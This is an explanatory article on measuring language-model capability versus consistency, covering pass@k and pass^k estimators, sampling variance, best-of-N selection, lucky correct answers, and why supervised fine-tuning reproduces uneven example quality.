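# Why a supervised fine-tuned model can produce good answers yet fail to produce them reliably

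## What capability and consistency mean, and how each is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a huge body of general writing, which produces a base model, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts. An SFT model can write an excellent answer on one try and a poor one on the next, even though the model and the prompt are the same.

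Suppose ten people ask a supervised fine-tuned model, in exactly the same words, whether they may take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. Six get a good reply, which explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, and advises them to check with a pharmacist, giving the name of their tablet. Two get a flat yes. One gets sound advice that cites a nonexistent study, and one gets sound advice in a tone so contemptuous that few people would finish reading it. A good answer must be correct, safe, honest and respectful, so the model scores six out of ten. It can answer this question well, but it does not do so reliably.

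### One reply is one draw from a distribution

The model builds each reply out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the reply so far. The software then samples one token, which means picking it at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the reply and repeats the step. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model and a prompt x together define a probability distribution p(y | x) over every possible reply y. The user sees one draw from this distribution. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluation work nevertheless runs each prompt once and treats the output as the model's behaviour.

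A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Before sampling, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 flattens them to 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most likely token. Greedy decoding always picks that token instead of sampling.

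In theory, greedy decoding gives the same reply every time, but hosted models often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A different order rounds differently, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics processors also matter, and that in models that reason at length, a tiny early difference can grow into a different chain of thought. Greedy decoding still removes most of the variety, but it does not remove the errors. If the single greedy reply happens to be the flat yes, all ten people get it.

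Decoding settings act on a distribution that training has already shaped, and three kinds of training matter most here.

SFT raises the probability of each example answer given its prompt, token by token. It is the first of the three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of answers to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. The SFT model then writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

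Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which replaces reinforcement learning with a simple cross-entropy loss. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), this makes the procedure resemble supervised learning.

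### Capability, consistency and mere sameness

Capability means that the model can produce a good answer to a prompt. Since a model has some tiny chance of producing almost any text, capability needs a numerical measure, usually success within a stated number of tries. Consistency means that the model gives a good answer every time it gets the same prompt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents (language models that act through tools such as a browser or a database), expresses capability as "Can we do this at all?" and consistency as "Can we still do this reliably?"

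Capability and consistency, as used here, both concern good answers. Some published measures instead treat consistency as sameness, whether or not the answers are good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted a measure of reliability independent of raw success, and an operator may well prefer an agent that fails on the same tasks every time. But a model that answers the ibuprofen question with a flat yes all ten times would score 1, even though it has no consistency in the sense used here because it never gives a good answer.

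The vocabulary varies in other ways. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines "capability" as the average success rate of a single run and "reliability" as the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call the average "accuracy", success within k tries "coverage", and success on all k tries "consistency". Their terms are the closest to the ones used here, where coverage measures capability. Under these different definitions, the same agent could count as highly capable in one paper and mediocre in another on identical data, so comparing results across papers requires checking the formula behind each term.

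### Counting successes

Let p be the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is good. Three quantities follow from it if the tries are independent:

- pass@1 = p, the chance that a single answer succeeds;
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k answers succeeds;
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k answers succeed.

The chance of at least one success in k tries and the chance that all k tries succeed are equal at k = 1, but they diverge quickly as k grows. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of single tries. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is about 98%, while its chance of succeeding all three times is about 42%.

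Nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate it. They sample n answers to the prompt, count the c answers that pass, and compute

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The pass@k formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who needed it to score computer programs against unit tests. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, where one success among several attempts is little comfort to the customers who got the failures.

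Both formulas come from counting groups of answers. If c of the n recorded answers are successes, there are C(n, k) possible groups of k answers, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The share of all-failure groups estimates the chance that k tries all fail, and one minus that share is pass@k. Likewise, C(c, k) groups contain only successes, and their share estimates the chance that k tries all succeed.

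With the ten ibuprofen replies, n is 10 and c is 6. For k = 3 there are 120 possible groups, of which 4 contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 0.967, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 0.167. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.6 for p in the formulas is a shortcut that gives 0.936 and 0.216, which understates pass@3 and overstates pass^3. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased for pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that it is biased for pass^k because it in effect draws from the recorded answers with replacement, so it can count one lucky answer several times as if it came from separate tries.

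The counting method gives a nearly useless estimate for a prompt when k equals n, because there is only one group to count. Ten replies with six successes, for example, give a pass@10 of exactly 1 and a pass^10 of exactly 0. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem so they could report results for k up to 100.

Their paper also shows why a claim about capability must specify k. It tested Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public GitHub code. For each of three programming problems, the paper gives the probability that one Codex sample passes the tests. The remaining columns below follow from those probabilities.

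| Problem | p | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.349 |
| Sum the odd numbers that sit in even positions | 0.17 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Undo a cyclic shift of letters in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.000 |

When p is 0.005, ten attempts by Codex to undo the cyclic shift will all fail about 95% of the time, so ten failures do not establish that p is zero. In a hundred attempts, Codex has a fair chance of succeeding at least once. Even on the easiest problem, where it succeeds 90% of the time, it writes ten good programs in a row only about a third of the time.

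Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the good answer among the k samples. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score when an oracle that already has the unit tests picks the best sample. A user who receives a single reply gets a correct one at the pass@1 rate, however high pass@100 is. Pass@k depends on the sampling temperature too, and the best temperature varies with k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8, since more varied samples are more likely to include a success.

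All of this assumes that each answer either passes or fails. Unit tests can determine this for code, but tone, candour and safety come in degrees, so someone has to decide what counts as a pass. If the tester of the ibuprofen replies cared only about the medical content and its honesty, the contemptuous reply would pass and c would be 7. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, scores every run on a scale and counts a score of 0.75 or above as a pass. Moving that threshold within the range 0.70 to 0.80 barely changed the ranking of models by pass^3, which kept a rank correlation of at least 0.89 with the original order. At 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74. So a modest disagreement about what counts as good may have little effect on how models rank, while a much stricter standard can reorder them. Either change also alters p and every figure computed from it.

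### Two models with the same average

So far p has belonged to a single prompt. Benchmarks contain many, and the average over them can hide exactly the difference that matters.

Suppose model A succeeds half the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Running each task once gives a score of about 50% for both models, but running each task ten times shows the difference. Rabanser and colleagues note more generally that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The table adds two more models. Its last column is the per-task variance p(1 − p), averaged over tasks, which is the standard measure of how much a pass-or-fail outcome varies when the same prompt is repeated.

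| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 | average p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: p = 0.5 on every task | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| B: p = 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: p = 0 on every task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: p = 0.9 on every task | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.349 | 0.09 |

Model A can solve practically every task within ten tries but solves none of them reliably. Extra tries don't help Model B, because it fails the same tasks every time. A developer would treat the two quite differently, because A can already produce good answers and needs to do so more often, whereas B can't produce good answers to half the tasks, at least in any realistic number of tries.

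Spread is how much quality varies among a model's answers to one prompt. It is as large as possible for A and zero for B and for C, which is worthless. Model D has more spread than B or C but a far better average. A drop in spread is therefore no evidence that a model's answers improved, since the model may have settled on either the good answer or the bad one. The average and the spread can also rise together, as they do when a task goes from p = 0 to p = 0.5.

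In the table, B beats D on pass^10, 0.5 against 0.349, although most people would rather have D. Pass^10 requires all ten attempts at a task to succeed. D fails 10% of the time on every task, so it usually fails at least once in ten attempts. Someone who had to process the same request thousands of times without checking the results might choose B, provided they knew which half of the tasks it could do. D is better for occasional questions. Neither pass@1 nor pass^k is enough to choose between them without some knowledge of how the model will be used.

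Averaging p^k over tasks gives a result at least as large as raising the average p to the power k, because the curve p^k bends upwards. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states that pass^k is at least as large as the average rate would imply under independence whenever k tries share a hidden condition, such as the task they belong to, that shifts their success rate. By the same logic, pass@k is at most as large as the average rate would imply. Variation between tasks therefore raises pass^k and lowers pass@k without changing pass@1. This is why Milletarì and Kundu insist on computing both metrics for each task before averaging. Pooling B's results into one rate of 0.5 and applying the formula would give it a pass@10 of 0.999, the same as A's.

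Real systems fall between A and B. On *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of software-engineering work by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of single tries and passed all three tries on 29.2% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, as for model A, it would have passed all three tries on about 8% of tasks. If it had either always passed or always failed each task, like model B, the figure would have been 43.5%. An older result from Yao and colleagues is similar. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail customer-service tasks on a single try, and its pass^8 was about 25%. A model like A would have had a pass^8 of 2%, and a model like B 61%. Both systems solve some tasks reliably, but on many others they succeed on some tries and fail on others.

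### Repeated draws, different prompts and rewordings

Scores vary for three reasons, which should be treated separately. Sampling is random, so repeated answers to the same prompt differ. Some prompts are harder for the model than others. The same request can also score higher or lower depending on how the user words it.

A standard identity, the law of total variance, keeps these apart. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses it to split the variance of a model's score into the variance between questions and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. For pass-or-fail scores the total depends only on the overall success rate, so A and B both have a total variance of 0.25. All of A's comes from repeated draws and all of B's from differences between tasks. Applying the identity a second time separates wording as well:

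total variance = variance between prompts + variance between wordings of a prompt + variance between repeated draws on one wording

Suppose the ibuprofen question has two common phrasings, and the model answers well 90% of the time with one and 30% with the other. If users split evenly between them, about six in ten get a good answer, as in the opening example. Of the total variance of 0.24, repeated draws contribute 0.15 and the wording contributes 0.09. A tester who used only the better phrasing would report that the model is fairly dependable, even though half of the users get a good answer only 30% of the time.

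The size of each part depends heavily on what is measured. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, wrote the request in ten ways, and collected 100 answers from each model to each version. The versions ranged from a few typing errors to a full change of strategy, such as assigning the model a creative persona. An automatic scorer rated originality, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each answer. Repeated draws accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. The version of the request accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Most of the rest came from the choice of model. Every version concerned the same bottle, so the experiment did not measure differences between tasks, and its figures for wording include changes well beyond paraphrase. The results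 show that one model at its default settings can be consistent on one aspect of quality and inconsistent on another.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from well-known benchmarks without changing the right answer, using typing errors, stray spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the openly available models they tested, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Typing errors and other damage to individual words hurt performance more than paraphrasing did in all eight models. But they ran each altered question only once, so a correct answer may have turned wrong because of the alteration or because the model's answers vary from one run to the next. They note that their figure for wording is an upper bound where generation is random. Separating the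 two effects requires running each of several wordings several times.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses such a design, treating items, prompt variants and repetitions as separate random sources of error. Averaging over more items, variants or repetitions reduces the error from that source. A thousand draws on a single wording give a precise estimate of p for that wording but no information about p for another. Wang makes a similar point about questions, using the example of a model that has no randomness and gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeating the test gives 50 each time, but a fresh set of 100 questions from the same source would typically shift the score by about five.

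Repeated draws hold the request fixed and vary only the sampling, so they show whether a model that can answer well does so reliably. This variation can be large. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions across many benchmarks, the noise from repeated answers usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks and found that a pass@1 score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

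## Testing whether the good answers are already there

A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to answer it, or it may be capable of a good answer but have sampled a bad one. To tell which, a tester can sample many answers to the same prompt, grade them all, and compare pass@k with pass@1. If both are low, the model rarely produces a good answer even in k tries. If pass@k is high and pass@1 is low, the model can produce good answers but usually doesn't.

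Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported an early and clear case in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, on only 7,500 worked examples, then drew 256 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from a 500-question subset of MATH, a set of competition problems.

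| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 256 answers correct | 97.7% | 72.0% |
| Average over the 256 answers | 48.2% | 7.9% |
| One answer per question | 49.5% | 7.9% |

Li and colleagues concluded that LLaMA-2 7B already had mathematical ability that many researchers had believed appeared only in much larger models or after heavy training on mathematical text. They said the main problem was an "instability issue", meaning that correct answers were present among the samples but a given try might not produce one. When they added fine-tuning data, the average rose steeply while pass@256 changed little, which fits this explanation.

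The paper also notes that LLaMA-2's scores of 97.7% and 72.0% are higher than GPT-4's published scores of 92.0% and 42.5%. The comparison favors LLaMA-2, which had 256 tries at each problem, with the answer key used to pick the best, while GPT-4 had one.

The 72.0% of MATH questions counted as solved include some that the model often gets right and may include others that it almost never does. An average of 7.9% means about 20 correct answers in 256, and since 28% of the questions had none, the others averaged about 28 each. But one correct answer is enough for a question to count. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 is 1 − (1 − p)^256. This equals one half when p is about 0.003, so a question that the model gets right 0.3% of the time has an even chance of counting as solved.

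### What one answer per question conceals

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured how much the usual single answer per question leaves out. They ran seven benchmarks on a range of models, once with greedy decoding and then 16 to 128 times with sampling at a temperature of 1.0. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small model from Meta:

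| Benchmark | Questions | Sampled runs | Greedy score | Average sampled score | Standard deviation | Best run minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 805 | 16 | 26.8 | 29.2 | 0.88 | 2.8 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 500 | 16 | 23.5 | 18.4 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| WildBench v2 (real users' tasks) | 1,024 | 16 | 29.6 | 26.2 | 1.65 | 5.7 |
| MixEval (mostly short answers) | 4,000 | 16 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
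| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 3,000 | 32 | 47.8 | 50.7 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1,319 | 128 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 2.50 | 13.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 128 | 58.5 | 31.8 | 3.62 | 18.3 |

Greedy decoding usually scored higher than sampling, and on HumanEval it scored nearly twice as high. A developer who sampled one answer per GSM8K question could have reported any score within a 13-point range. The decoding method can also change which model scores higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B-Instruct beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct under greedy decoding, 23.7 to 23.5, but lost to it under sampling, 16.1 to 18.4.

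The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy can be far larger on a single question than across a whole benchmark. On one GSM8K question about karate classes, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's greedy answer matched the answer key, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. A greedy evaluation scores that question the same as one the model always gets right.

Meta trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on people's preferences as well as on example answers, so these figures don't isolate the effect of SFT. They do show that a model's best answer can still be much better than its average one after further training.

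### What the standard deviations measure

In each sampled run, the model answers every question once and gets one score for the whole benchmark. The standard deviations in the table measure how much this score varies between runs. They are a poor measure of how much answers to a single prompt vary, because averaging over many questions cancels most of that variation. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a 64.4% chance of answering each GSM8K question correctly, the standard deviation would be 48 percentage points for one question and 1.3 for the average over 1,319 questions.

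That 1.3 is also the most that independent draws allow. If question i has success probability pᵢ and the average of these is p, then

standard deviation of the score = sqrt(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n ≤ sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

The two sides are equal when every question is equally hard; otherwise, the left side is smaller. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the limit is sqrt(0.644 × 0.356 / 1319), or about 1.3 points, but Song and colleagues report 2.5.

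Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 128 runs should be enough to estimate a standard deviation to within roughly 6%. One or two outlying runs probably don't explain it either, because the gap of 13.4 between the best and worst runs is about what 128 runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 would give. The reported standard deviation also exceeds the limit for Qwen2-7B-Instruct on GSM8K (1.74 against 1.24) and for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on HumanEval (4.92 against 3.76).

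Either the answers within a run were not independent, so that some runs went better or worse on many questions at once, or the published figures measure something other than the variation between complete, identical runs. We can't tell which from the tables, so 2.5 is not yet a safe estimate of how much a GSM8K score varies from sampling alone.

Scores also vary less on benchmarks with more questions. Song and colleagues attribute the steady scores on MMLU-Redux and MixEval to the narrow range of possible answers, but MMLU-Redux has 3,000 questions and HumanEval has 164. That difference alone would make the standard deviation on HumanEval about four times as large as on MMLU-Redux. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it is about five times as large, so most of MMLU-Redux's apparent steadiness comes from its number of questions.

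### Choosing the best answer with and without the key

Song and colleagues next tested how much Llama-3-8B-Instruct would gain if something picked the best of its samples. They compared oracle selection, which chooses using the correct answer or the final grade, with selection by two public reward models. The last column gives GPT-4-Turbo's average score for single sampled answers.

| Benchmark | Samples | Average sample | Greedy | Chosen by the two reward models | Chosen by oracle | GPT-4-Turbo |
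|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 16 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 30.0 and 31.2 | 41.2 | 50.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 32 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 63.1 and 63.9 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 128 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 84.2 and 85.7 | 98.3 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval | 128 | 31.8 | 58.5 | 60.4 and 62.2 | 92.1 | 84.1 |

With oracle selection, the small model beat GPT-4-Turbo on three of the four benchmarks. But oracle selection requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it isn't usable in practice. The reward models, which a real system could use, recovered more than half of the possible gain on GSM8K but very little of it on AlpacaEval 2.

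On HumanEval, choosing among 128 programs with a reward model scored only two to four points higher than taking the single greedy program. The average sample is also a poor baseline there. It scores 60 points below the oracle's choice, and greedy decoding gains 27 of those points without any selection, so much of the gap comes from sampling at a temperature of 1.0.

Drawing more samples does not necessarily make it easier to select a correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the best accuracy from selecting an answer by majority voting or with a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

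### Right answers reached by luck

Math tests usually check only the final answer, so a faulty solution that reaches the right number counts as a success. The more attempts a model gets, the more likely this is to happen.

Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 256 times per question would hit the right answer on about 23% of the questions. A language model can guess better by ruling out most values. If its guesses fall evenly on 20 plausible numbers that include the right one, 256 tries are almost certain to hit it.

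Lucky guesses are a bigger problem with multiple-choice questions. With four options and 32 tries, random guessing would find the right option at least once on 99.99% of questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did so on only 90.3% of MMLU-Redux questions, so this oracle score is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

The karate question shows how a faulty solution can match the answer key. Manny pays $60 for ten classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost per class he attends exceeds $10. How many classes can he miss? He has to attend at least six to keep the cost at $10 or less, so he can miss up to four.

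Qwen2-7B-Instruct's greedy answer is also 4, and Song and colleagues cite it as a success for greedy decoding. But the solution divides $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracts that price from the number of classes (10 − 6 = 4). The answer is correct only because the number of classes happens to equal the price limit in dollars. With twelve classes, the correct answer would be 6, but the same steps would give 12 − 5 = 7.

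Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, looked for lucky answers in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. They cut each chain at successive points, had the model complete it 128 times from each point, and recorded how often the answer was correct. This rate tends to rise along the chain if the solution is making real progress, but if the model is guessing, the rate stays near zero until the very end.

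On AIME 2024, 20% of correct solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14% of those from Qwen2.5-7B had such a late jump. None of those from Qwen3-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, had one. Bachmann and colleagues found that lucky answers greatly inflated pass@k for both Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2025. Their correction may go too far, though. They also found sound solutions that ended in a simple-looking calculation the model usually got wrong, which could cause a late jump too.

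People can also read the solutions. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check solutions step by step. A correct final answer counted as a false positive if its solution left out essential steps or contained a misapplied rule, a calculation error or a misreading of the problem.

On AIME problems, pass@N was far higher than the score for answers selected by a reward model, but the gap shrank when solutions also had to be sound. Much of the apparent room for improvement therefore came from false positives, which are flawed solutions with correct final answers. These were more common on harder problems and among general-purpose models than among models trained for mathematics. Not all of them were guesses, since a solution that skips steps may still rest on a real calculation.

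Correct answers are more trustworthy on easier problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three for each of 35 problems. One problem had a wrong answer in the key, and 96 of the other 102 solutions had valid reasoning. For problems that the model solved in at most 10% of its tries, 11 of 12 solutions had valid reasoning. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model's rare successes on grade-school problems mostly come from valid reasoning.

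Luck also explains little of Li and colleagues' result on GSM8K, because nearly half of all answers were correct, far more than guessing could achieve. Lucky guesses may have added a few of the hardest questions to the 97.7%. Luck could explain more of the 72.0% on MATH, where the problems were harder and average accuracy was low.

### Tasks that are hard to guess

A model is much less likely to succeed by luck when it must write a long answer that a machine can check. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Brown and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models 130 problems to prove in Lean and sampled up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. The share of problems with at least one valid proof kept rising as the number of attempts grew. With enough attempts, both models solved a larger share than GPT-4o did with one attempt per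 problem.

The same researchers tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects. To solve an issue, the model has to change the code so that the project's unit tests pass. It solved 15.9% of the issues in a single attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. According to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a reanalysis of these runs, an attempt took 9.9 steps on average, such as searching the code, planning and editing. Guessing therefore seems unlikely to explain the rise from 15.9% to 56%.

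Unit tests are less strict than a proof checker. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, but excluding those issues had little effect on the overall result.

Results from Pythia, an older family of small models, show how much the type of task can matter. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems when given one try at each, and 57% when given 10,000 tries. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. But a short numerical answer is also much easier to get right by chance than a working program, and we can't separate the two explanations from this comparison.

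Reading thousands of solutions by hand is impractical, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a metric called CoT-Pass@K. It is the same as pass@k, except that a solution counts as a success only if the final answer is correct and an AI judge approves the chain of thought.

The metric depends on how well the judge spots bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* with 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems. They damaged each solution in several ways and gave every version to three judges, including R1-distill, the metric's original judge. The table gives the share of solutions each judge approved.

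| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong value. They were mostly responding to whether the answer matched the text before it. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers whether or not the reasoning contained the same value.

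Taşaltı and colleagues also compared CoT-Pass@64 with ordinary pass@64 across two generations of models. Requiring the judge's approval lowered the score by an average of 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. Newer models may guess less, but these results can't establish that because judges overlook some broken reasoning.

### How much a large pass@k proves

Researchers still use pass@k as direct evidence of ability. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as testing "whether the correct reasoning path exists anywhere within the model's output distribution". When only the final answer counts, a success proves that the model can reach the right answer, but its reasoning may be as faulty as in the karate solution.

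It is also not enough to show that a model could produce a good answer, because it has some tiny chance of producing almost any text. *More Bang for the Buck* estimates that the share of SWE-bench Lite issues left unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^−0.12, so each doubling of k removes only about 8% of the issues still unsolved. The curve has no natural cutoff that separates the issues the model can solve from those it can't.

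One safeguard against lucky guesses is to require several correct answers. If a model guesses at random among AIME's 1,000 possible answers, requiring three correct answers in 256 attempts instead of one cuts the share of questions it solves by luck from 23% to about 0.2%. This does not help if the model is guessing among 20 plausible numbers, including the correct one, because each would come up about 13 times. In that case, the tester needs an estimate of how often a guesser would succeed, or a task that is harder to guess.

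A low pass@k can also underestimate what a model can solve if the token limit cuts its answers short. When Taşaltı and colleagues ran two small Qwen3.5 models on the AIME 2026 problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, at least 84% of the answers hit the limit. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens increased pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where an answer key or a program grades the answers. The same test would work for the ibuprofen question if someone graded each reply. A model is unlikely to write several good paragraphs by accident, but the grader can make mistakes. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of bad replies, a model that writes 256 bad replies has a 92% chance of getting at least one pass. Oracle selection on AlpacaEval 2 carries a similar risk, because an AI judge scores the answers and the highest of 16 scores may partly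 reflect the judge's errors. A tester should have someone regrade a rare success on an open-ended task before treating it as evidence of ability.

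## Why imitation training leaves answers uneven

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is part of the reason a model that can produce good answers may fail to do so on many tries. SFT trains the model to match example answers closely, and a model can do that without answering well every time.

### The model copies a mixed set of examples

SFT minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For each example answer, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer, so likely answers cost little and unlikely ones cost a lot. Let q(y | x) be the distribution of example answers to a prompt x, and p(y | x) the model's own distribution. Averaged over the examples, the loss is

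loss = −Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Adding and subtracting Σ q log q splits it into two parts:

loss = −Σ q log q + Σ q log(q / p)

The term −Σ q log q is the entropy of the examples. It measures how varied they are, and training cannot change it. The other term is the KL divergence from the example distribution to the model, which measures how much the two differ. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the KL divergence, and a perfect learner reproduces the examples in the proportions in which they occur.

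Suppose 60% of the example answers are good, 30% mediocre and 10% poor. The table compares three models on these examples, treating each grade as a single answer and using natural logarithms.

| Model's answers: good / mediocre / poor | Loss |
|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.90 |
| 90% / 8% / 2% | 1.21 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | infinite |

Any user would prefer the model that is always good, but it has the worst loss because it gives no probability to the bad answers in the data. Training would pull the 90% model back towards 60%. If ten answers are sampled from the perfect copy, at least one is good 99.99% of the time (1 − 0.4^10), but all ten are good only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10).

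Most real datasets have one answer per prompt, so the mixture comes from the answers to similar prompts. If nothing in a prompt indicates whether a careful or a careless person wrote the answer, the best prediction gives some probability to each kind of answer.

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" (Meta, 2023) argues that annotators differ a good deal in how well they write, and that a model fine-tuned on their answers learns the whole range, including the worst work. The best annotators' skill also limits how well the model can write. People compare answers more consistently than they write them, which is one argument for RLHF. Two of the Meta team's observations fit this account. Results improved notably when the team set aside millions of outside examples and used a smaller set of 27,540 better ones. And when the team checked 180 examples by hand, the model's answers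 were often about as good as the annotators', as one would expect if the model imitated them closely. Neither observation isolates the effect of uneven writing from that of other differences between the datasets.

Copying the mixture does help capability. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how often an answer drawn from the data has less than 1/N of the probability under the model that it has in the data. The paper proves that keeping this rare is necessary and sufficient for success when something picks the best of N draws. It also shows that training on this loss tends to keep it rare, even when the KL divergence over whole answers stays large. That would explain a high pass@k, but it doesn't ensure that a single answer is usually good.

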